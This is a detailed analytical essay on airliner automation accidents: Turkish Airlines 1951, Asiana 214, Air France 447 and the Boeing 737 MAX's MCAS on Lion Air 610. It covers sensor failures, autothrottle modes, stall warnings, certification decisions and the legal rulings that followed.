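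The statistics understated the risk. Boeing estimated that in 2008 its newer 737s had 456 false height readings without a warning. The fleet flew about 7.98 million hours that year, so the rate was one every 17,500 flight hours. For the accident aircraft, the Board calculated one every 23 hours, assuming an average flight of three hours. A single troublesome aircraft cannot represent a fleet, but recorded data from other airlines also contained several times as many false readings as pilots had reported.

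Another problem was that the rate of premature retard flare was measured per flight hour. That rate was well below the level that would have required action, but the failure can only do this harm during an approach, which takes up a small part of each flight. If the relevant part of the approach lasts five minutes of a three-hour flight, for example, the rate per hour of approach is 36 times the rate per flight hour. The Board suggested calculating such risks using only the time during which a flight is exposed to them.

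### The Safety Board and Dekker

Both reports accept that the crew did not understand what the false height reading would do and could not have learned it from their training. Both describe the result as an automation surprise, the research term for automation doing something its operators did not expect. They differ mainly over how much the crew should have done despite this.

The Board emphasizes the moment the aircraft passed 1,000 feet. Turkish Airlines required crews flying in cloud to abandon an approach that was not stabilized by then. An approach is stabilized when the speed, thrust, flaps and checklists are all as they should be for landing. Here the flaps were not fully out, the engines were at idle, the speed was too high and the crew had not done the checklist. Going around would have saved the aircraft, and the crew could have done it without understanding the altimeter. The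 rule exists partly to leave pilots free to watch the instruments on the final stretch, and none of the three was watching them.

Dekker finds no good evidence that the crew rushed the approach. They had anticipated the late turn by lowering the landing gear early, and by the time they were on the glide path, only the last flap setting and the checklist remained. He argues that crews judge as they go whether an approach is still workable, and that the early signs that this one was going well were stronger than the later signs of trouble. The Board cites similar research and agrees that the crew's behavior was not unusual. This explains why they continued, but it does not weaken the case for the rule, since a fixed limit is most useful when pilots judge that they can continue.

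Dekker also suggests that the crew may have chosen the right autopilot deliberately, so that the automation would not rely on the faulty left altimeter. The evidence for this is thin. Turkish Airlines crews used the right autopilot whenever the copilot was flying, and on this flight it had been on since Turkey. During the approach the crew also tried to engage the left autopilot, which would make little sense if they were trying to isolate the left side. Dekker's wider claim, that the crew had no reason to connect the altimeter with the thrust, holds without this suggestion.

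Neither report can fully explain the last 24 seconds. The Board says it is unclear why the crew missed the falling speed. Dekker points to the checklist and to the design of the speed display, a moving strip of numbers. A pilot has to read the strip, but could judge the speed on an older round dial from the position of the needle. The Dutch Safety Board (2010), in a summary of its findings, says that every other crew faced with similar altimeter problems had coped with them. This indicates that the failure was survivable, but not that pilots could be relied on to catch it, because sooner or later a crew could be expected to be looking elsewhere.

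Their sharpest difference concerns the remedy. In March 2009 Boeing advised crews to monitor the speed, attitude and mode indications carefully. The Board recorded this among the measures taken. Dekker objected that telling pilots to distrust the machine and "stare harder at it" contradicted decades of research and left a path by which a single failure could still cause an accident. He has the better of this argument. Careful monitoring will catch some failures, but the Turkish crew had three pilots and still did not manage it. (A single faulty sensor was to play a similar part in the 737 MAX accidents.)

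According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 New York Times investigation claimed that the Dutch investigators had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and American officials. The Board's report does call the autothrottle design unsafe and says that Boeing should have recognized a safety problem in 2004. But its main conclusion covers the false reading, the controller's late turn and the crew's failures without mentioning the decision to let one altimeter control the thrust.

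### A mode that leaves the thrust alone

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco with all the relevant sensors working. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The weather was clear and the crew were flying a visual approach. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* records that the glide path's radio beam had been out of service since June. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who had come from the Airbus A320 and was still in training on the 777. The pilot beside him was an instructor on his first trip in that role, and a third pilot was observing. They joined the final approach 14 nautical miles out and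 slightly high, then accepted an instruction to hold 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway. It is hard for an airliner to lose height while staying slow enough to land, and by the 5-mile point the aircraft was well above the proper path.

The pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. In this mode, as in Airbus's open descent, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, but the aircraft may climb or descend to reach the altitude selected on the mode control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet there in case they had to go around. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the thrust increased and it began to climb.

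The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. That is reasonable in flight level change, where the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, the pilot had to do this himself. But from then on nothing was controlling the speed, because he was using the nose to aim for the runway, as pilots normally do on a visual approach, and believed that the autothrottle was maintaining the speed. The displays showed HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed.

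The crew nearly got out of the mode by accident. Pilots flying by eye commonly switch off the flight directors, the display bars that show where to point the nose. If both are off, the 777's autothrottle goes back to holding the selected speed. The pilot flying had his off, but the instructor's remained on.

### The missing wake-up

The 777 has a protection, which pilots call the wake-up, that would normally have prevented the accident. If the autothrottle is armed but not active and the speed falls too low, it switches itself on and adds thrust. It does not do this in HOLD during a flight level change, because it then counts as already active, even though it is not moving the levers. The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, as it would have in nearly every other situation.

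At 500 feet, the speed had just come down to the correct 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly above the proper path. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the speed was still dropping rapidly and the aircraft was about to sink below the path. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's rules called for a go-around in these conditions. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not add power until they were below 100 feet, too late for the engines to produce thrust in time. The 777 hit the seawall at 106 knots.

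Regulators had come across the same logic while certifying the Boeing 787. An FAA test pilot descending in flight level change found that the speed fell and the autothrottle did not wake up, and he raised the matter with Boeing. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that the rules did not require a wake-up, but thought pilots would find the exceptions inconsistent and recommended removing them. Boeing kept the design and added an explanation to the 787's manual. The argument for keeping it is that the autothrottle should not override a pilot who has deliberately taken over the thrust levers, as it did the Turkish copilot. The risk is that pilots come to depend on a protection that works almost all the time, and would most likely meet the exception when the aircraft was already too slow.

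The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed four failings, all by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, monitored the speed inadequately and went around too late, and the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with the inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. This division is a little artificial, because a pilot can deactivate speed control unintentionally only if the design lets a movement of the thrust levers do so, and the NTSB itself said that the complexity had made such a mistake more likely. But the crew could see the runway, and for about the last half minute both that view and the speed display showed that the approach was going wrong. Christopher Hart, then the agency's acting chairman, said that the crew "over-relied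 on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

### Different errors and different remedies

At Amsterdam the pilots' selections were sensible, but the automation wrongly treated the aircraft as landing. It relied on four conditions that normally occur together only during a landing, and a false height reading satisfied the one that had not been met. At San Francisco the automation had correct data and carried out what the pilot had selected, but that was not what he thought he had selected. Both approaches had started too high, so at first the crews wanted idle thrust and had no reason to question it. Both aircraft had an instructor in command and an extra pilot watching, which evidently offers limited protection when everyone has the same mistaken idea or is busy with the same task.

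Better knowledge could have helped more at San Francisco than at Amsterdam. A pilot who knows about HOLD can check for it, or push the levers forward by hand. A Turkish Airlines pilot who knew that the autothrottle used the left altimeter would have had reason to switch it off after the first false warning, but only if the crew noticed the false reading. On many flights, crews did not. The more dependable remedy for the Amsterdam problem is an autothrottle that rejects a height the other altimeter contradicts.

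Such a remedy already existed in 2009. From 2006, new 737s came with software that allowed retard flare only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. The software ran on a newer autothrottle made by Rockwell Collins, but not on the Smiths autothrottle in about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed. No authority had made the comparison mandatory, even on aircraft that could run it. Tests for the Dutch investigation also showed that the comparison could not always prevent a premature retard flare, and that the Collins autothrottle sometimes acted on readings labeled as unusable, which its designers had not intended.

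Within a week of the crash, Boeing's Safety Review Board reversed its earlier view and declared the problem a safety issue. Boeing began preparing instructions for updating the Collins software and looked into adding a comparison to the older autothrottle. The FAA later ordered American operators to replace the autothrottle computers on the older aircraft. The Dutch Safety Board had also asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning, since three pilots had not noticed a flashing box.

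Training changed too. European rules did not include recovery from an approaching stall in recurrent training, so the Turkish captain had last been required to practice it about thirteen years earlier, when he qualified on the 737. The copilot, who reacted correctly within a second, had qualified two months before the accident. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its recurrent training in July 2009, and in December the FAA published guidance for 737 training that included the effects of false radio heights. A rule adopted in 2013 has required American airlines to train their pilots regularly in stall recovery since 2019.

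After San Francisco, the NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. It asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle modes, a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed, and work on a design that would keep the speed of Boeing's wide-body aircraft from falling too low in any phase of flight.

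## Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

Early on 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330-200 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings became false. The autopilot and autothrottle switched themselves off within about five seconds of each other, whereas the autothrottle at Amsterdam and San Francisco had stayed on without holding the speed. The aircraft's engines and controls still worked. The copilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

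The wreckage lay 3,900 meters underwater, and search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives the fullest account of their contents in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, open tubes that point into the oncoming air. Computers compare the pressure in the tube with the pressure of the undisturbed air outside, and the difference grows roughly with the square of the speed. On flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, so the measured difference had shrunk by about 95 percent.

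The A330 has three of these probes, each with an electric heater, and the heaters worked that night. But high tropical storm clouds can contain huge numbers of ice crystals, which bounce off the outside of a probe but collect inside the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. On flight 447, the airspeed was wrong for 29 seconds on the left display, 54 seconds on the standby instrument and at most 61 seconds on the right display.

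Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe after earlier airspeed losses, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. EASA had reviewed those cases and decided not to make the replacement mandatory. The old probes exceeded the certification standard, but most of the reported airspeed losses had happened in conditions the standard didn't cover. An aircraft flying well within its flight envelope could therefore take its probes outside their operating envelope. The BEA asked EASA to study what high-altitude clouds are made of and revise the certification criteria to match.

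The three probes fed separate computers, but all three probes flew through the same cloud. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed strays too far from the others, they discard it, and if the remaining two then disagree, they reject those as well and switch to alternate law. They also switch if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, a check that Airbus included to catch blocked probes. This check worked on flight 447, but the central display showed the pilots no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. It listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the list kept changing.

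The false speeds also distorted the altitude reading. The computers correct the outside pressure for the aircraft's speed, so when the speed reading dropped sharply, the right-hand display falsely showed a loss of about 330 feet.

### From cruise to stall

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The other copilot was 37 and had 4,479. The captain had implied that the less experienced man would stand in for him, but had not said so in front of both copilots. The less experienced copilot had been uneasy about the storms ahead and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the heavy aircraft to climb far. The crew had just turned 12 degrees left to avoid weather on the radar and were slowing for turbulence.

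| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Angle of attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | About 2.5° | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:49 | Nearly 37,500 ft | Just under 5° | After the other copilot tells him to descend, the pilot flying has lowered the nose from 11° to about 6°. |
| 2:10:51 | 37,500 ft | About 6° | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls again. |
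| 2:10:57 | Still climbing | About 10° | The airframe is probably shaking hard. |
| Soon after 2:11:06 | 38,000 ft | 16° | The aircraft reaches its highest point. All three speed readings are correct again, at about 185 knots. |
| 2:11:45 | 35,000 ft | Over 40° | The captain has just returned. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| 2:12 | 31,500 ft | About 40° | The pilots tell the captain that they have no valid indications. |
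| 2:14:28 | Sea level | Above 35° | The recordings end. |

(The first angle assumes that in level flight the angle of attack equals the angle of the nose above the horizon.)

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. Engines have little power to spare at that height. The autothrottle had been reducing thrust to slow the aircraft, and when it disconnected, it locked the engines at 84 percent of fan speed, below the 95 percent needed for level flight. The pilot flying unlocked them 13 seconds later, but by then the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, faster than engine power alone could sustain. Even nine seconds into the continuous stall warning, lowering the nose could have brought the aircraft back into its flight envelope.

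The BEA finds it fairly easy to understand why the pilot flying first pulled back on the stick. He was startled, the display showed a loss of height, and he had wanted to climb anyway. The BEA can only suggest possible reasons why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in leveling the wings, or have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. A minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he said he had the impression they were going fast, pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. Pilots learned in theory classes that shaking could mean either a stall or excessive speed, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

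The other copilot, in the left seat, noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to go down, but then went back to looking for the fault. On an Airbus, one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick. Shortly before the captain returned, the left-seat copilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying anything.

Someone walking into the cockpit could tell little from the aircraft's attitude. In the last recorded second, its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but it was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving over the sea at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at an angle of about 45 degrees.

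### Flying in alternate law

The switch to alternate law meant the pilot flying could stall the aircraft. The only signs of the switch were some symbols on his display and a message on the central display that protections were lost. The left-seat copilot read the message aloud, but the pilot flying may not have taken it in. If he didn't, a stall warning would have made little sense to him.

The change also affected handling, because in this version of alternate law the stick moves the roll controls directly and the pilot must work to keep the wings level in turbulence. At first the pilot flying overcorrected, moving the stick almost from stop to stop. In pitch, the aircraft still holds its path when the pilot releases the stick, so it was best to do very little. The BEA thinks he may have carried his large roll movements over into pitch.

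In an older aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls, and feels the stall coming through the controls. The A330 in alternate law trims itself, so the pilot doesn't feel this. On Flight 447, the horizontal stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight. Without enough thrust to keep its speed, an A330 in alternate law will eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick. Regulators had accepted this behavior because the protections in normal law prevent a stall, but the pilot of Flight 447 had lost those protections and had no physical cue to warn him.

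### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The A330 measures its angle of attack with vanes that line up with the passing air. The vanes need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which prevents false alarms. The stall warning uses the highest valid reading and is silent when there is none.

Deep in the stall, air was hitting the aircraft from far below its nose, so the forward-facing pitot probes measured very little speed. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. After that, when the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed could rise above 60 knots and restart the warning. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it. The warning came back ten times in all.

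In effect, the stall warning came on in response to the correct action and stopped after the wrong one. This probably hindered the captain most, because he arrived as the warning stopped and then heard it come and go amid other noise in the cockpit. The intermittent warning cannot explain how the stall began, because the crew had already heard the warning for 54 seconds without mentioning it. The BEA doubts that anyone could have saved the aircraft by the time the warning became intermittent, but suggests that a warning that never switches off might help in other cases of blocked probes.

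False speed readings had also cut the stall warning short at the beginning. An A330 can fly at a larger angle of attack when it is slow, so the computers set the warning threshold according to speed. When all three speed readings dropped, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The warning sounded twice within ten seconds of the disconnection, for about a second each time at most, and the left-seat copilot asked, "What is that?" The warning should have sounded for several seconds longer.

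### What the flight directors showed

The flight directors, the bars that show where to point the nose, need at least two valid airspeed sources. With fewer, the bars disappear, but the system stays on, and the bars return as soon as two speeds agree. The autopilot and autothrottle come back only if a pilot presses a button.

On flight 447 the flight director bars disappeared and returned several times. Before the failure they had been guiding the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. At 2:10:26 they returned in vertical speed mode with a target of 6,000 feet per minute upward, the rate at which the aircraft happened to be climbing. From 2:10:47 until 2:11:40 they stayed on the displays with a target of 1,400 feet per minute upward, so they were guiding the pilots to keep climbing for nearly all of the continuous stall warning. The flight mode annunciator showed the new mode, but neither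 pilot mentioned it.

Nobody can know whether the pilot flying was following the flight director bars. The aircraft's pitch stayed close to what the bars indicated, slightly above it on average, and the BEA considers it likely that they influenced him. Because the bars disappear when the data is bad, they seem trustworthy when they return. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch off the flight directors for this reason, but pilots must recognize the failure first. The investigators question whether the bars should return automatically.

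### Why the autopilot lets go at the worst time

The A330's autopilot disconnects when the system can no longer determine which measurements are reliable. Pilots therefore tend to have to take over when the data is least reliable. Because the control law depends on the same data, they also lose flight envelope protections.

There are good reasons for the autopilot to disconnect. In two earlier A330 and A340 incidents, crews re-engaged it when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot acting on a falsely low speed can move the controls far too much for the actual speed. In another two incidents, the autothrottle stayed on, and engine fan speed swung between 48 and 100 percent.

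But the pilots' fallback does not require an airspeed reading. They are supposed to set a known thrust and hold the nose about 5 degrees above the horizon, using attitude sensors that do not depend on the pitot probes. An autopilot could presumably do the same for a minute or two. The Boeing autopilots described earlier already hold a steady attitude when they reject a landing beam, though the freighter crew at Sydney was slow to notice when this happened. The risk should be smaller in level cruise with a clear warning. In a BEA simulation in which the pilot flying did not touch the stick, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

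### What the pilots had practiced

Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. The exercise took place at low altitude and set off none of the messages that filled the display on flight 447, so the crew may not have recognized that they were facing the same problem. They said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Air France's version of that procedure also reserved the immediate actions for failures that dangerously affected the flight, which pilots tended to associate with hitting the ground.

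The pilots had practiced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the A320. These exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where conditions differ from those in cruise, and the trainees knew that the stall was coming.

| | Take-off or approach | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed lost for each extra degree of angle of attack | 5 knots | 25 knots |
| Spare engine power | Plenty | Very little |

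At cruising speed, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning, and in alternate law turbulence alone can set the warning off. Near the ground, a pilot can respond to a warning with full thrust and the nose about 12.5 degrees up, which was Air France's procedure after take-off. The pilot flying did something very similar at 37,500 feet, where it could not work.

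Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had no chance to learn it on the job. On this flight the autopilot was engaged about four minutes after take-off. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying had spent 61 hours in the air and made two take-offs and one landing.

### Thirteen flights that ended safely

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s, closely related aircraft with similar cockpits, had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. In 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight, and in nine the stall warning sounded. One reading remained wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, several times longer than on flight 447. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed inside their flight envelopes. Most crews kept their existing attitude, and five deliberately descended after a stall warning,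 one by 3,500 feet.

This is the best evidence for those who blame the pilots. An ordinary crew could survive the failure by changing very little.

But there is no sign that any of the 13 crews used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not identify the failure correctly. Investigators reviewed crews' statements from 17 similar events and found that many had considered the stall warning inconsistent with what was happening. Regulators had classed the loss of airspeed as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft, recognize the problem and apply the procedure. The earlier flights showed that pilots were managing only to steady the aircraft. Because those flights all landed safely, Air France, Airbus and the authorities concentrated on replacing the probes and treated the existence of the procedure as enough protection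 in the meantime.

Thirteen safe outcomes are also too few to show that the risk was acceptable for a failure that could kill everyone on board. If each crew had had a one-in-five chance of losing control, there would still have been a 5 to 6 percent chance that all 13 kept control. The real risk was probably much lower, since the BEA knew of other events that it could not study for lack of data.

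Another case, in November 2003, was closer to the accident. Both pilots of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. Each time the stall warning sounded, they pushed hard forward, so the load factor swung between almost 2 g and slightly below zero for four minutes. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The Air France crew was evidently not alone in pulling back when startled, but it was much less common for pilots to fail to push forward when the stall warning sounded.

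### Who was responsible

The BEA does not assign blame. Its account of what happened consists mostly of the crew's actions and omissions, which it attributes mostly to factors outside their control, including training, the lack of an airspeed message, the flight directors and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It concludes that the safety model had a common weakness. The model relied on pilots first to control the aircraft and then to find the right procedure, but a crew that has completely lost track of what is happening can do neither. Both steps could therefore fail together, as the three probes could in a single cloud.

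Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, trace the crew's confusion to automation. They argue that automation, by keeping aircraft away from dangerous conditions, also keeps pilots from learning what those conditions are like. If it suddenly stops, the crew can find themselves in a situation it had never let them enter. They accept that modern cockpits have made flying much safer. But while most kinds of accident have become rarer, loss of control has not, and it accounted for 43 percent of deaths in airline accidents between 2010 and 2014. The argument is a good fit for the pilot flying. However, it explains why pilots are vulnerable better than it explains why this crew failed, since 13 other crews with much the same automation and presumably similar habits kept control.

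Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, used flight 447 as an example of what she calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The pilots of flight 447 controlled the elevators, which followed the stick throughout, but they lacked the information and practice to use that control well. The companies that could have supplied both had an interest in treating the crash as pilot error.

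French courts have disagreed about whether failings by Airbus and Air France caused the deaths. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) explains that a manslaughter conviction required proof of negligence and of a link between that negligence and the crash. In 2023 a lower court found that both companies had made mistakes but acquitted them because nobody had proved the link. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed.

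On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible." It found that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the probes and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its pilots. The court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against them" and that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which they acted.

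Earlier incidents support much of this. Both companies knew that probes were icing up, and crews were not using the procedure the companies relied on. "Solely" is harder to accept as a description of causes, since the aircraft would almost certainly have stayed in the air if the pilot flying had done less. It makes more sense as a judgment about who had the time and information to prevent the accident. Airbus and Air France had years to act on the earlier incidents, while the crew had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

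Both companies have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed the pilots. Airbus emphasized what it considered the crew's erratic behavior and poor decisions. Its lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said the verdict had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety," and Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court. Air France did not immediately comment, AFP reported. Lawyers had warned that further appeals could take years. These appeals would address points of law, not what happened in the cockpit.

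## Nose-down commands on false data: the 737 MAX and Qantas 72

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when its data became unreliable. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept acting on false data, repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. It relied on one angle of attack sensor at a time, but using more sensors does not always prevent this kind of failure. In 2008, an Airbus A330 with three sources of the same data also pitched down on a false reading, injuring more than a hundred people.

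Much of what the public knows about the design of MCAS comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it, judge Boeing severely but quote company emails and test records at length.

### A function for steep turns

In 2011, to compete with a more efficient Airbus A320, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, and the previous version's engines had only 17 inches of ground clearance, so engineers mounted the new ones further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. In a wind-up turn, a test maneuver in which the pilot steadily tightens a high-speed turn, the control column became easier to pull when it should have kept resisting. Small vanes on the wings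 did not fix the problem, so Boeing turned to software.

An airliner's tail has a horizontal stabilizer with hinged elevators along its rear edge. The pilot's column moves the elevators, and an electric motor moves the whole stabilizer, usually to trim the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it is far enough out of position, they cannot overcome it.

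MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The pilot then had to pull harder on the control column, as the rules required. The first version activated only if the load factor was also high, as in a tight turn. Airliners almost never meet all these conditions with passengers on board. This version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

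### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing's test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, the program's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. The tail has less effect at those speeds, so the new version could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before.

The redesign also dropped the requirement for a high load factor, which had given MCAS a second input from a different instrument. Without this check, a false angle of attack alone could trigger MCAS in a normal climb. As on the Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam, an important function depended on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. MCAS alternated between the left and right sensors from flight to flight.

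MCAS could also activate repeatedly. A pilot could use the trim switches on the control wheel to stop it and bring the nose back up, but if the angle of attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. This makes sense if the aircraft is close to a stall, but if the sensor was stuck at a high value, MCAS would keep reactivating for as long as the pilot kept trimming against it.

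Boeing's engineers raised both problems. In December 2015 one of them asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had undone a test pilot's attempts to trim, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague did not consider repeated activation a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that a false reading did not require a redesign.

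### What Boeing did not reassess

The new version of MCAS could activate in ordinary flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that examined the certification in 2019, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speed.

Boeing had studied pilots' reactions to a false activation only in wind-up turns. It recorded the results in an internal document that it revised six times between July 2015 and June 2018. The wording on reaction times barely changed, although the third revision included the increase to 2.5 degrees. Engineers and test pilots decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single one. They recorded their reasoning in an email, not in the certification documents.

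A failed angle of attack sensor on a 737 MAX sets off several warnings as well as MCAS. The NTSB found in 2019 that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had considered how pilots would cope with all of them at once.

A few hours after the program's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope," which was true of the first version. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

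Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it repeatedly told regulators that MCAS now operated at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. This is compatible with the panel's finding that the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so nobody there had all of it. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

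Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. They noted that calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact."

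### Four seconds or ten

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would step in quickly. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

Boeing expected pilots to treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the trim motor runs without a command. Pilots stop it by flipping two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnect the motor. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognize a runaway and deal with it within four seconds. The international panel found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

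Boeing had reason to doubt the figure as early as November 2012, when two of its pilots tried a runaway in a simulator. One, with a colleague's help, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds, and the aircraft gained too much speed for him to recover. He rated the outcome catastrophic. An engineer asked whether trained pilots would react quickly enough to justify the "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating. It did not tell the FAA about the slow reaction, since no specific rule required it to. The chief engineer of the MAX program, who had approved MCAS, told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had only recently learned of the test. When he approved MCAS, he also had not known that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

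The House committee gives this test great weight, perhaps too much. It was a simulator exercise in a steep turn with an early version of MCAS, so it does not show how long a crew would take to respond during a climb. But one of the two pilots responded too slowly, even though both were professional test pilots. That was a good reason to test the failure on ordinary crews with all the warnings sounding.

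A pilot's delay in stopping MCAS mattered more after the redesign. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle of attack sensor, which MCAS was using that day, read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's stick shaker falsely warned of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

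The displays should also have shown a message when the two angle of attack sensors disagreed. The software showed it only on aircraft with an optional gauge, so the message was missing from more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had planned to correct it in 2020.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time until he handed control to the copilot, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off.

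The crew never used the cutout switches. They had not been trained on MCAS, and the manual did not describe it. Pilots' unions at American and Southwest Airlines said their members had not heard of it either until after this crash. An early design for the MAX included a cockpit light for MCAS. It would have come on only when MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have warned this crew, but it would have told pilots that the system existed.

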